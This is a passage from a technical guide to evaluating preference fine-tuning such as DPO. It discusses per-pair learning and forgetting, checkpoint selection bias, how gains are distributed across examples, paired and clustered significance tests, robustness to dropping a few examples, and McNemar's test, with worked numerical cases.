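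| 1 | −30, −28, −25, −24, −22, −21 | Still wrong | never | 0 | step 200 |
| 2 | −2, +1, −1, +2, +4, +5 | Newly right | step 300 | 1 | step 400 |
| 3 | +6, +9, +12, +15, +19, +22 | Still right | step 0 | 0 | step 200 |
| 4 | +3, +4, +1, −1, +2, −3 | Newly wrong | never | 2 | never |

The average policy margin rises from −5.75 to 0.75, while ranking accuracy is 50% at both the start and the end. One pair gained its correct ranking and another lost it, but neither number shows this.

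Each pair falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was right at the start and whether it is right now. Chen and colleagues plotted the average loss and reward margin of each group during training. Part of the pattern in these plots follows from how the groups are defined. A newly right pair must have a positive reward margin, since its policy margin went from below zero to zero or more. A newly wrong pair must have a negative reward margin, and hence a loss above its starting value of 0.69. The averages for pairs that stayed right or stayed wrong are more informative, because the definitions don't determine which way their margins moved. Pairs also move between groups from one checkpoint to the next, so a group's average can change even if the values for the pairs that remain in it do not.

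The first step from which an example stays learned depends on what counts as learned. Gao and colleagues require the reward margin to exceed a threshold δ and never fall back. Over saved checkpoints, with $\rho_t(i)$ as the reward margin of pair $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the learned step is

$$L_i = \min\{\,s : \rho_t(i) > \delta \ \text{ for every checkpoint } t \ge s\,\}$$

They set δ to 0.4, at which the model's implied probability that a rater picks the chosen response is 60%. Pair 1 in the table meets this threshold from step 200, although the model never ranks it correctly. How far the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen to meet the threshold depends on beta. At a beta of 0.1 it has to widen by 4, but at 0.01, which Gao and colleagues used in their training experiments, it has to widen by 40. Long responses reach a fixed threshold on a summed margin more easily, so it helps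 to compare learned steps among pairs of similar length.

An example's learned step could change until the run ends, and a longer run could still change it. If an example crosses the threshold only at the last checkpoint, there are no later checkpoints to show whether it falls back. If an example never crosses, the evaluator should record "not learned by step 500" rather than 500, because including 500 in an average would treat the end of the run as the moment of learning.

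A forgetting event is a change from right to wrong between two consecutive scorings. With $R_t(i)$ equal to 1 when the model ranks pair $i$ correctly at checkpoint $t$ and 0 otherwise, the number of forgetting events is

$$F_i = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[R_t(i) = 1 \text{ and } R_{t+1}(i) = 0\big]$$

A count of zero can mean either that the model learned to rank the pair correctly and kept doing so, or that it never ranked the pair correctly, so the count is only useful alongside the group.

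### Forgetting events in image classifiers

These counts come from research on image classification. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network forgets individual images while it trains on a single task. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs, meaning that the network learned them at some point and never got them wrong again. The share was 31.3% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

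How often an image was forgotten depended in large part on the image itself. The number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.89 between two seeds and 0.98 between totals over two sets of five seeds. Toneva and colleagues also ran a control that shuffled the real updates but kept their size, so the weights changed without the model learning. Chance forgetting was rare in this control, with most images forgotten less than once on average and none more than twice.

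The network tended to misclassify the images with the most forgetting events by a wider margin when it forgot them, so these images did not simply sit near the boundary between right and wrong, where a tiny change is enough to flip them. An evaluator can make the same check on preference pairs by measuring how far the policy margin drops below zero after each forgetting event.

Frequent forgetting can also point to bad labels. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, those images were among the most forgotten and none was unforgettable. A preference pair that keeps flipping may have a doubtful label, so it is worth reading, though ambiguous or unusual examples also flip often.

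Scoring every image after every update would have taken too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up for training. Their counts are therefore lower bounds. *MEST* (2021), a paper on training networks on small devices, defines the events between consecutive passes through the data, which is closer to scoring a panel at saved checkpoints. If a pair goes from right to wrong and back between two checkpoints, the change isn't counted, so forgetting counts are comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint schedule.

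The stability that Toneva and colleagues found may not carry over to preference fine-tuning. Their networks started from random weights and were trained on each image many times, whereas DPO starts from a capable model and often goes through the data only once. Examples therefore have far fewer chances to be forgotten, and forgetting counts of zero or one do little to distinguish them.

### The order in which models learn preference pairs

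Gao and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to DPO. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and computed the learned step of the same 300 held-out pairs in all 40 runs. No run trained on these pairs, so the order in which they were learned could not simply reflect when each one appeared in training. They report that each model learned the pairs in a consistent order even when the data and seed changed, and they interpret this as evidence that some pairs are inherently more difficult. They show the agreement between runs only as coloured matrices, so its exact strength is hard to judge.

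The paper does give figures for a substitute that takes less computation. Gao and colleagues trained models on half of the data, measured the loss on the pairs in the other half and averaged the results over three runs. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was 0.92 or 0.93. An evaluator who only wants to rank pairs by difficulty can use the final loss from a few runs, which gives almost the same order as hundreds of scorings during training. But the final loss doesn't show which pairs the model learned and then forgot.

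Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, offer one reason why a model learns some preferences before others. They used DPO to teach a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to answer "Yes" to statements that match a persona and "No" to statements that do not. The loss fell faster for personas whose matching and non-matching statements were further apart in the model's internal representations. When they trained two personas together, the loss fell faster for the one with more influence on the shared update, and that influence depends on the same distance. Their curves are averages over a whole persona, so they do not show whether the same holds for individual statements.

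### Why training rarely corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues' study did more than any other early work to draw attention to individual pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three seeds each on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. In each run they sorted 1,000 randomly drawn training pairs into the four groups as training went on. The finding that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest comes from one Pythia run. Chen and colleagues say their main results held across all three models and all seeds, but they show the other runs as plots without stating the share of wrong rankings corrected.

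If DPO corrects fewer than 10% of wrongly ranked pairs, average accuracy can rise only slightly. Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly before any fine-tuning. If its accuracy was similar when DPO began, correcting a tenth of the wrongly ranked pairs would add about five percentage points, minus any loss from pairs that became newly wrong. Public models changed even less on a separate validation set. Zephyr went from 41.5% before DPO to 42.1% after it, and Tulu 2 from 41.9% to 42.1%. These are net changes, so they could hide larger numbers of newly right and newly wrong pairs.

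Theorem 4.1 in the paper explains how the loss can fall so far with so few corrections. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one, so that a positive $c$ means the reference model has the pair wrong. This is the reference model's policy margin with the sign reversed, and the DPO loss on the pair becomes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta + c)\big)$$

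The current model ranks the pair correctly when $m_\theta \ge 0$, which is the same as $\beta(m_\theta + c) \ge \beta c$. Since $-\log\sigma$ falls as its argument rises, the condition becomes

$$\ell \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The table shows the loss at which its ranking changes.

| Reference model's error, $c$ | Threshold at beta 0.1 | Threshold at beta 0.01 |
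|---|---|---|
| −10 (already right) | 1.313 | 0.744 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |

At a beta of 0.1, if the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 10, the pair's loss must fall by more than half, to 0.313, before the ranking becomes correct. If the margin is 50, the loss must fall to 0.0067, about a hundredth of its starting value. Conversely, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a margin of 10 stays correctly ranked until its loss rises above 1.313.

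The theorem is an exact restatement of what a correct ranking means, so it holds for any pair, but it does not predict how far training will move a given pair. For the hardest pair in the table, the gap between the log-probabilities has to move by 50 whatever the value of beta. The correction looks much easier in the second column of thresholds, where beta is 0.01, because the loss only has to fall to 0.474. Someone comparing runs with different betas should therefore look at the policy margins rather than the loss.

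Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for another preference loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains the model to widen the gap on every pair by a fixed amount. If that amount is 5 and the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by 10, the ranking is still wrong when the loss is zero.

Length accounts for some of the largest errors. In one of the hardest pairs that the paper prints, a user says they will check a VPN provider's reviews. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's error is 457.6, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss would have to fall to roughly 10<sup>−20</sup> for the model to rank the pair correctly. The loss instead rose to 3.05, averaged over three seeds, so training moved this pair in the wrong direction in at least one run. No plausible amount of training would make a particular paragraph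 more likely than a two-word reply. A low correction rate therefore shows that the model's rankings by total probability hardly changed, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed to learn what people prefer.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the rankings would be after perfect training on the true shares of raters who prefer each response. For four public models, this ideal accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points above the actual accuracy, depending on the model and on whether they normalised for length. The ideal is probably too high, because it is based on only four raters per pair, and where all four agreed, the researchers assumed that 99.9% of people would. With a beta of 0.1, ideal training would then widen the gap by 69. But if the true share were 90%, all four raters would still prefer the chosen response 66% of the time, and ideal training would widen the gap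 by only 22.

### Later parts of the run

In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, the win rate, judged by GPT-4 on 500 responses, rose with ranking accuracy at first and then fell. To test whether distance from the reference model caused the fall, they multiplied the reference term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. Factors of 1.25 or more strengthened the reference model's influence, and the two measures then moved in the same direction, which suggests that distance was part of the cause. They speculate that pushing margins too far damages abilities learned in pretraining. The main comparison used prompts from the training data, but an appendix also plots both measures on the test set.

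Because these win rates are averages, only the results for each prompt at each checkpoint would show whether responses got slightly worse on all prompts or much worse on a few kinds.

Newer results on rankings look more favourable. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested several methods that learn from ranked lists of responses, and all of them brought the models' rankings closer to the target order than before training. Pairwise accuracy generally improved too. These results need not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the training methods differ and because an average can improve while most of the initial errors remain. A direct test would count how many of the pairs each model initially got wrong were corrected after training.

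### Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its gains

If the same panel is used to pick the best of many checkpoints and to report its gain, the reported gain will tend to be too large. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true average gain of 2 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten measured gains will be about 3.5 points on average. In practice, errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, which reduces the bias, but searching over several betas and learning rates increases it.

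Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each example is even worse. If training has no effect and the random error in a judge's scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of ten scores will average about 0.77 above the true value. Every kind of example will then seem to have improved.

The simplest remedy is to split the panel before training, then use one part to choose the checkpoint and the other to measure the effects. An evaluator can also decide in advance to use the last checkpoint, or report the results at every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues chose their checkpoint by the loss on half of the test set and tracked rankings on training pairs, so chance variation in the tracked pairs' rankings could not influence the choice.

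The same problem arises with any setting that researchers tune on their evaluation prompts. Gao and colleagues then trained only on the easier pairs, and chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after comparing win rates on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests. They reported final results on AlpacaEval 2 with a different judge, and on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, their method beat its closest rival by 2.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, but by only 0.3 on Arena-Hard. With Llama 3 8B, the leads were 1.8 and 0.7 points. Tuning may not be the reason for the smaller leads, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. Their method beat ordinary DPO by at least 6 points in all four comparisons, more than the choice of one setting is likely to produce.

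## Measuring how the total gain is shared among examples

After choosing a checkpoint, the evaluator has one effect $d_i$ for each of the $N$ examples in the panel, such as a change in a judge's score or in a per-token margin. The mean effect was 0.10 in all three constructed cases: A (all 100 prompts gain 0.10), B (five gain 2.0) and C (60 gain 0.5 and 40 lose 0.5). Other summary statistics easily distinguish the cases.

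| Statistic | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Share improved | 100% | 5% | 60% |
| Share made worse | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 and 0 | −0.50 and 0.50 |
| Total gains | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total losses | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Share of total gains in the top 1%, 5% and 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 20%, 100%, 100% | 1.7%, 8.3%, 16.7% |

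### What each summary leaves out

The median is the effect on the middle example. It is zero in case B, where most prompts did not change, but in case C it is five times the mean even though 40% of the prompts got worse. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest effects before averaging, which makes it less sensitive to a few large errors by the judge. But in case B the entire effect comes from the extreme values, so trimming removes it. If the mean and the trimmed mean differ a lot, the evaluator should read the examples in the tails before deciding which to rely on.

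The share of prompts that improved ignores the size of each gain, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 2.0. The measure is more useful if the evaluator sets a minimum effect before seeing the results. With a minimum of 0.2 points, for example, 0% of prompts clearly improved in case A, 5% in case B and 60% in case C. In case C, the other 40% clearly got worse, while no prompts did in cases A and B.

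These shares need confidence intervals too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for shares, which stays accurate in small samples. The 95% interval is 2% to 11% for the 5% share in case B, and 50% to 69% for the 60% share in case C.

Quantiles show the shape of the distribution, and their confidence intervals can be read from the sorted effects. With 100 independent examples, the 40th and 61st values in ascending order enclose the population median with at least 95% confidence. In case C these values are −0.5 and 0.5, so we can't tell from this sample whether the typical prompt gained or lost. Extreme quantiles need far more data. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nothing above the population's 99th percentile, and reducing that chance to below 2.5% takes about 370 examples.

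Real training runs also have similar mean gains but different shares of improved pairs. In the second stage of Bhandari and colleagues' two-stage experiments, the mean per-token margin on held-out pairs rose by 0.024 in a run on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 0.023 in one on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. But 51.3% of the pairs improved in the PKU-SafeRLHF run, compared with 60.9% in the HelpSteer2 run. In another HelpSteer2 run, which trained on coherence and then on verbosity, the mean rose by 0.004 even though most of the 422 pairs got worse and only 43.1% improved.

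### Keeping gains and losses apart

The mean is the difference between two totals, divided by the number of examples:

$$\bar d = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad G = \sum_i \max(d_i, 0), \qquad L = \sum_i \max(-d_i, 0)$$

In case C, total gains $G$ are 30 and total losses $L$ are 20, so losses cancel two thirds of the gains. Cases A and B each have total gains of 10 and no losses. Reporting both totals shows when losses offset gains, but it can't distinguish A from B. To distinguish them, the evaluator sorts the examples by effect and computes how much of $G$ comes from the top 1%, 5% or 10% of all examples. The top 5% would account for 5% of $G$ if the gain were perfectly even, but in case B they account for all of it.

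The denominator should be total gains, not the net gain $G - L$. In case C, the 20 largest gains add up to 100% of the net gain and all 60 gains add up to 300%, so these percentages can't sensibly be read as shares.

Economists usually describe concentration with a Lorenz curve, which sorts people from poorest to richest and plots the cumulative share of income that they hold. The Gini coefficient condenses the curve into one number, from 0 when everyone has the same income to nearly 1 when one person has it all. Both rely on incomes not being negative. In case C the curve falls to −200% after the 40 losses and then climbs to 100%, and the usual formula

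$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |d_i - d_j|}{2N^2 \bar d}$$

gives 2.4. Case B gives only 0.95, so the Gini coefficient makes case C look far more concentrated, although no prompt there holds more than 1.7% of the gains. The cause is the mean in the denominator, which losses pull towards zero. If 51 prompts gained 0.5 and 49 lost 0.5, the coefficient would be about 25, and with one or two more losses it would be undefined or negative. An evaluator who wants a Gini coefficient can compute it on the gains alone, entering zero for every example that did not improve. It is then 0 in case A, 0.95 in case B and 0.40 in case C. The losses need a separate calculation.

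Top shares also need a realistic baseline. If training has no effect and the measured effects are normally distributed noise around zero, the top 1% of examples will hold about 7% of the total gains, the top 5% about 26% and the top 10% about 44%. A top-5% share of 26% is therefore no evidence of a concentrated gain until the evaluator has corrected the observed spread for noise. In a panel of 100 prompts, the top 1% is a single prompt, so the top-1% share means little without a panel of thousands.

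Most pairs can improve even when a minority of them accounts for most of the total gain, so calling a gain broad can be misleading. In the two UltraFeedback runs of Bhandari and colleagues, about 80% of the pairs improved in the second stage. But the quarter of pairs with the widest margins before that stage accounted for 64% of the net gain in one run and 77% in the other, calculated from the averages they report for each quarter. The quarter with the largest gains must account for at least as much.

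### Which null hypothesis each test addresses

A before-and-after comparison on the same examples should use a paired test, which works on the differences $d_i$. The same questions are usually hard for any two models, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third when the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Scores from before and after fine-tuning will often be more strongly correlated than that. Suppose the scores in case C had a standard deviation of 2 before training and were unrelated to the effects. Treating the two sets of scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 0.29 for the gain of 0.10, compared with 0.049 for the paired test.

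The paired t-statistic divides the mean effect by its standard error, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the effects:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 examples, a value above 1.98 is significant at the 5% level. Case A has no variation, so the formula would divide by zero. The other two cases give these results.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
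| Paired t-test | The mean effect in the population is zero | t = 2.28, p = 0.025 | t = 2.03, p = 0.045 |
| Bootstrap, 95% interval for the mean | The same, if the evaluator checks whether the interval contains zero | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Sign test | Among examples that changed, gains and losses are equally likely | 5 against 0, p = 0.063 | 60 against 40, p = 0.057 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The effects have a symmetric distribution around zero | p = 0.063 | p = 0.057 |

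The gain is significant by the t-test in both B and C, although only 5% of prompts improved in B and 60% in C. Because the test concerns the mean, a significant result is evidence that the average gain over many more such prompts would probably be positive, not that a typical prompt improves. When a few prompts have equal gains and the rest have zero, as in case B, t is roughly the square root of the number of gains, whatever their size. Five gains of 0.2 would give the same t as five gains of 2.0.

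A larger sample does not spread a gain over a larger share of the prompts either. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions as case B, t would be about 23, but 95% of the prompts would still be unchanged.

The bootstrap draws many new samples of 100 from the observed effects, with replacement, and recomputes a statistic each time. The spread of the results gives an interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a mean, because a simple formula exists, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. It is useful for trimmed means and top shares, although the new samples cannot include rare large effects that the original sample missed.

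The sign test comes closest to a test of breadth, but it usually discards examples that did not change. If 50 prompts out of 1,000 improved and none got worse, its p-value would be extremely small even though 950 prompts had stayed the same. Its result can also have the opposite sign from the mean effect. In the HelpSteer2 run where 43.1% of pairs improved, a sign test would show that losses were significantly more common than gains (p-value of about 0.006), although the mean effect was slightly positive.

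The Wilcoxon test ranks the effects by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. Researchers often describe it as a test of the median, which is right only if the effects are symmetric around their median. Otherwise, a rejection may reflect a lopsided distribution. In case C all effects have the same size, so their ranks are tied and the exact test reduces to the sign test. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.046 for the same data, which is below the 5% threshold, while the exact p-value is above it.

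When each example is scored only as right or wrong, McNemar's test replaces these tests. For continuous effects, the most direct evidence of how widespread the gain is comes from the share of examples that improved by at least the chosen minimum, reported with its interval and alongside the share that got worse by at least that much.

### Small panels and skewed effects

The t-test relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the mean of a large sample approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues dispute that typical evaluations are large enough for this. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with right-or-wrong answers and known true accuracies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from smaller evaluations contained it less often, and the bootstrap had the same weakness.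 They say this limitation also applies to paired before-and-after comparisons, and give fine-tuning as one example.

A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points in coverage would change few decisions, but the shortfall is larger when effects are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose exactly 5% of all possible prompts gain 2.0 and the rest gain nothing, so the true mean is 0.10. The number of gaining prompts in a sample of 100 follows a binomial distribution, and the 95% t-interval contains the true mean in only 88% of samples. Nearly all the failures come from samples with two or fewer gaining prompts. These samples underestimate both the mean and its standard error, so the gain looks smaller than it is and the estimate looks too precise. A skewed histogram of effects is therefore a reason to use a larger panel, regardless of the t-test result.

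### Prompts that come in groups

All the calculations so far assume independent prompts. Many panels contain variants of one template, several questions about the same document, or several pairs that share a prompt. Training tends to affect such relatives alike, and ten of them carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends first adds up the deviations from the mean within each group $c$, and only then squares them:

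$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose the 100 prompts of case B come from 20 templates with five variants each. If the five gains fall in five different templates, the clustered standard error is 0.039 and t is 2.58. If all five gains fall in the same template, the standard error rises to 0.097 and t falls to 1.03, because only one of the 20 templates improved and that counts as one success no matter how many of its variants the panel includes.

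Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as the naive ones on real evaluations of Anthropic models. The largest ratio came from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. These figures are for single models' scores. The effects of training may correlate more weakly or more strongly within groups than the scores do, so the evaluator has to compute clustered standard errors from the differences in score.

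Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when a fixed number of problems comes from fewer sources. A small mathematics model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school maths questions from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten templates of ten variants each. The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by

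$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between problems from the same source. With $\rho$ at 0.74, as Qiu estimated for these templates, 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. Coding tasks from the same software repository resembled each other much less, with a typical $\rho$ near 0.03. At that value, 100 tasks from ten repositories would be worth nearly 80.

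Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. With tasks from only two repositories, coverage fell to 53%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals were too narrow in small simulated evaluations. Qiu corrects for this by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other sources and widening the interval to match, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy in the concentrated samples. For preference fine-tuning, the earlier results would have to be effects of comparable training runs, which few teams have, so it is easier to draw the panel from many sources at the start.

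The evaluator also needs to keep the group labels in the table of results for individual items. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes paired and clustered comparisons from such a table.

### How many examples carry the conclusion

In case B, removing two of the five prompts with large gains is enough to make the mean effect non-significant at the 5% level. With one of them removed, t is 2.03, which is still significant. With two removed, the mean of the remaining 98 effects is 0.061 and t is 1.75. An evaluator can check any conclusion this way, by finding the smallest number of examples whose removal would overturn it.

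| Conclusion to overturn | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain is significant at the 5% level | not applicable | 2 prompts | 1 prompt |
| The mean effect is above zero | impossible | 5 prompts | 20 prompts |

In the first row, case C looks more fragile than case B because its t-statistic was only just above the threshold, and losing one ordinary gain of 0.5 takes it below. The second row shows that no single prompt matters much to the size of the gain in case C. Testing significance alone doesn't separate how concentrated the gain is from how close the result was to the threshold, so both rows belong in a report.

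The examples whose removal lowers the mean gain most are those with the largest gains, so finding them takes no search. The effect on a t-statistic is harder to predict, because removing an extreme gain also reduces the standard deviation. If 99 prompts gain 0.05 and one gains 8.05, t is 1.6. Removing that one prompt leaves 99 identical gains, which are much stronger evidence of a positive mean.

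For more complicated estimates, trying every subset is out of the question. Choosing four points to drop from 400 allows over a billion combinations, which would take more than 33 years at one second each, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out. Their approximation gives each data point a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the point stays in and 0 if it is dropped. The estimate $\phi$ is then a function of the weights, and a first-order Taylor expansion around the full dataset gives

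$$\phi(w) \approx \phi(1) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - 1)\,\psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

The influence score $\psi_i$ is the approximate amount by which the estimate falls when point $i$ is dropped. The analyst sorts the scores, adds up the largest ones until the sum is enough to change the conclusion, and then repeats the analysis once without those points. If the conclusion changes, the analyst knows it is fragile, but if it doesn't, dropping some other set of the same size might still change it.

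For a mean effect, $\psi_i = (d_i - \bar d)/N$, so the approximation's error is easy to see. In case C each gain has a score of 0.004, which gives a predicted mean of zero after 25 removals. The true number is 20, because the formula does not account for the number of prompts shrinking with each removal. In case B each gain has a score of 0.019. Removing all five gives a predicted mean of 0.005, and removing any of the unchanged prompts would raise it, so no set of removals brings the predicted mean to zero, even though removing the five gains brings the true mean to zero. For two removals, the predicted mean of 0.062 is close to the true 0.061. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, a 2023 study of gene activity, defends the method on the ground that the approximation is least accurate when many points must be removed, and a conclusion that holds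 up until then is not worrying.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several approximations on ordinary linear regression and found that many failed to detect when removing less than 1% of the data could overturn a conclusion. One cause is masking, in which one outlier hides the influence of another until the first is removed. The only method that passed all their tests removes the single most influential point, repeats the analysis, and then looks for the next. This is practical for a table of effects, where each analysis takes a fraction of a second.

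### Why precise results can still be fragile

Broderick and colleagues applied the test to published economic experiments. In a trial of small loans in Mexico covering about 16,500 households, access to the loans reduced business profits by an estimated 4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. This estimate was not significant, so its sign was already uncertain. Removing a single household made it positive, and removing 15 produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars. In an experiment on public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign of even precisely estimated effects. Removing 5% or even 10% of the data did not overturn other results.

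A result with a small standard error may still not be robust, because standard error and robustness depend on sample size in different ways. For a mean effect, robustness to dropping a given percentage of examples depends mainly on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which is about 0.23 in case B. The t-statistic multiplies this ratio by the square root of $N$. In the version of case B with 10,000 prompts, an evaluator would have to remove 497 of the 500 gains to make the result insignificant, so a handful of prompts no longer decides it. But the whole gain still comes from 5% of the prompts. Both the count and the percentage are worth reporting, because a count of two suggests that chance or a few judging errors could have decided the result, and a percentage of 5 shows that a small change in the mix of prompts could make the gain disappear.

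### Two votes at the top of a ranking

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approximation to rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each language model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. The top two were both preview versions of GPT-4, and those two votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues confirmed every rank change they report by refitting the scores without the removed votes, but their search may have missed others.

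On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and better questions made this ranking more robust. They may be right, but MT-bench also ranked only six models, so its top two may simply have been further apart in score, and the paper finds that sensitivity depends on that gap. Close rankings outside model evaluation can also be sensitive. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to swap the top two teams.

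The same applies when a developer chooses between two nearly tied checkpoints. If two prompts determine which has the higher mean, the result is best reported as a tie on this measure, and the developer can choose on other grounds, such as which checkpoint has fewer losses on important prompts.

The two deciding votes were not necessarily mistakes. A strong judge model rated them atypical, but a user may have had a good reason for preferring the weaker model's answer. Broderick and colleagues found the same sensitivity in simulated data that had no errors and fitted the model perfectly, whenever the effect was small compared with the variation around it. They advise against discarding results that fail the test, and suggest making weaker claims about how far those results generalise.

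Part of the influence also comes from the search itself, because every dataset has a most influential set of examples. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) worked out how large the greatest influence should be by chance in linear regression in *Testing Most Influential Sets*. Their test divides the rest of the data into blocks, finds the most influential set in each, and uses the results to estimate how often chance would produce an influence as large as the observed one. When the data have heavy tails, a few ordinary points can have a very large influence, so a large change after removing them may be normal. The test does not apply directly to Bradley-Terry rankings, which use a different kind of regression.

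The five gains in case B could be genuine too, in which case deleting them would remove the only improvement that training produced. An evaluator should include them in the headline figure and also report the result without them. The removal test only drops examples from the evaluation of a finished model. To find out which training pairs produced the five gains, an evaluator would have to remove pairs from the training data and retrain the model.

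## Counting changes when each answer is right or wrong

When a checker marks each answer as right or wrong, the effect of training on a prompt can only be +1, 0 or −1, so four counts describe all the effects. Suppose an evaluator collects one answer to each of 1,000 prompts before training and another after, and accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. Cases D and E both fit this result.

| | D: right after | D: wrong after | E: right after | E: wrong after |
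|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 | 699 | 1 |
| Wrong before | 90 | 210 | 31 | 269 |

In case D, 90 prompts are newly right and 60 are newly wrong. In case E, 31 are newly right and only one is newly wrong. Writing $n_{01}$ for the number of newly right prompts and $n_{10}$ for the number of newly wrong ones, we have

$$\text{net change} = n_{01} - n_{10}, \qquad \text{churn} = n_{01} + n_{10}$$

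The net change is 30 in both cases, but churn is 150 in case D and 32 in case E. The two accuracies put only loose limits on churn. A rise from 70% to 73% could come with a churn of 30, if no right answer became wrong, or of 570, if all 300 wrong answers became right and 270 right ones became wrong.

Percentages of newly right and newly wrong prompts need a stated denominator. The 60 newly wrong prompts in case D are 6% of all prompts but 8.6% of the prompts that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The second percentage is better for comparing models of different accuracy, because only prompts that a model answered correctly before can become newly wrong.

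### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for such tables in 1947. Its null hypothesis is that newly right and newly wrong prompts are equally likely, so that the expected net change is zero. If $m$ prompts changed, the number of newly right ones then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of $m/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}/2$. Subtracting the mean from the observed count and dividing by the standard deviation gives

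$$z = \frac{n_{01} - m/2}{\sqrt{m}/2} = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{\sqrt{n_{01} + n_{10}}}$$

In case D, z is 30/√150, or about 2.45, with a p-value of 0.014. In case E, z is 30/√32, or about 5.30, and the p-value is about one in ten million. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy runs from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points in case D and from 1.9 to 4.1 in case E. Without pairing, z would be 1.49 in both cases, and neither gain would be significant.

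Churn also determines how many prompts an evaluation needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 1,300 prompts if 15% of answers change, as in case D, but only about 280 if 3.2% change, as in case E.

The test is the sign test applied to right-or-wrong scores, so it too ignores prompts that did not change. Training can have an effect even when z is zero, as when 75 prompts are newly right and 75 are newly wrong, which here means that 15% of the answers changed.

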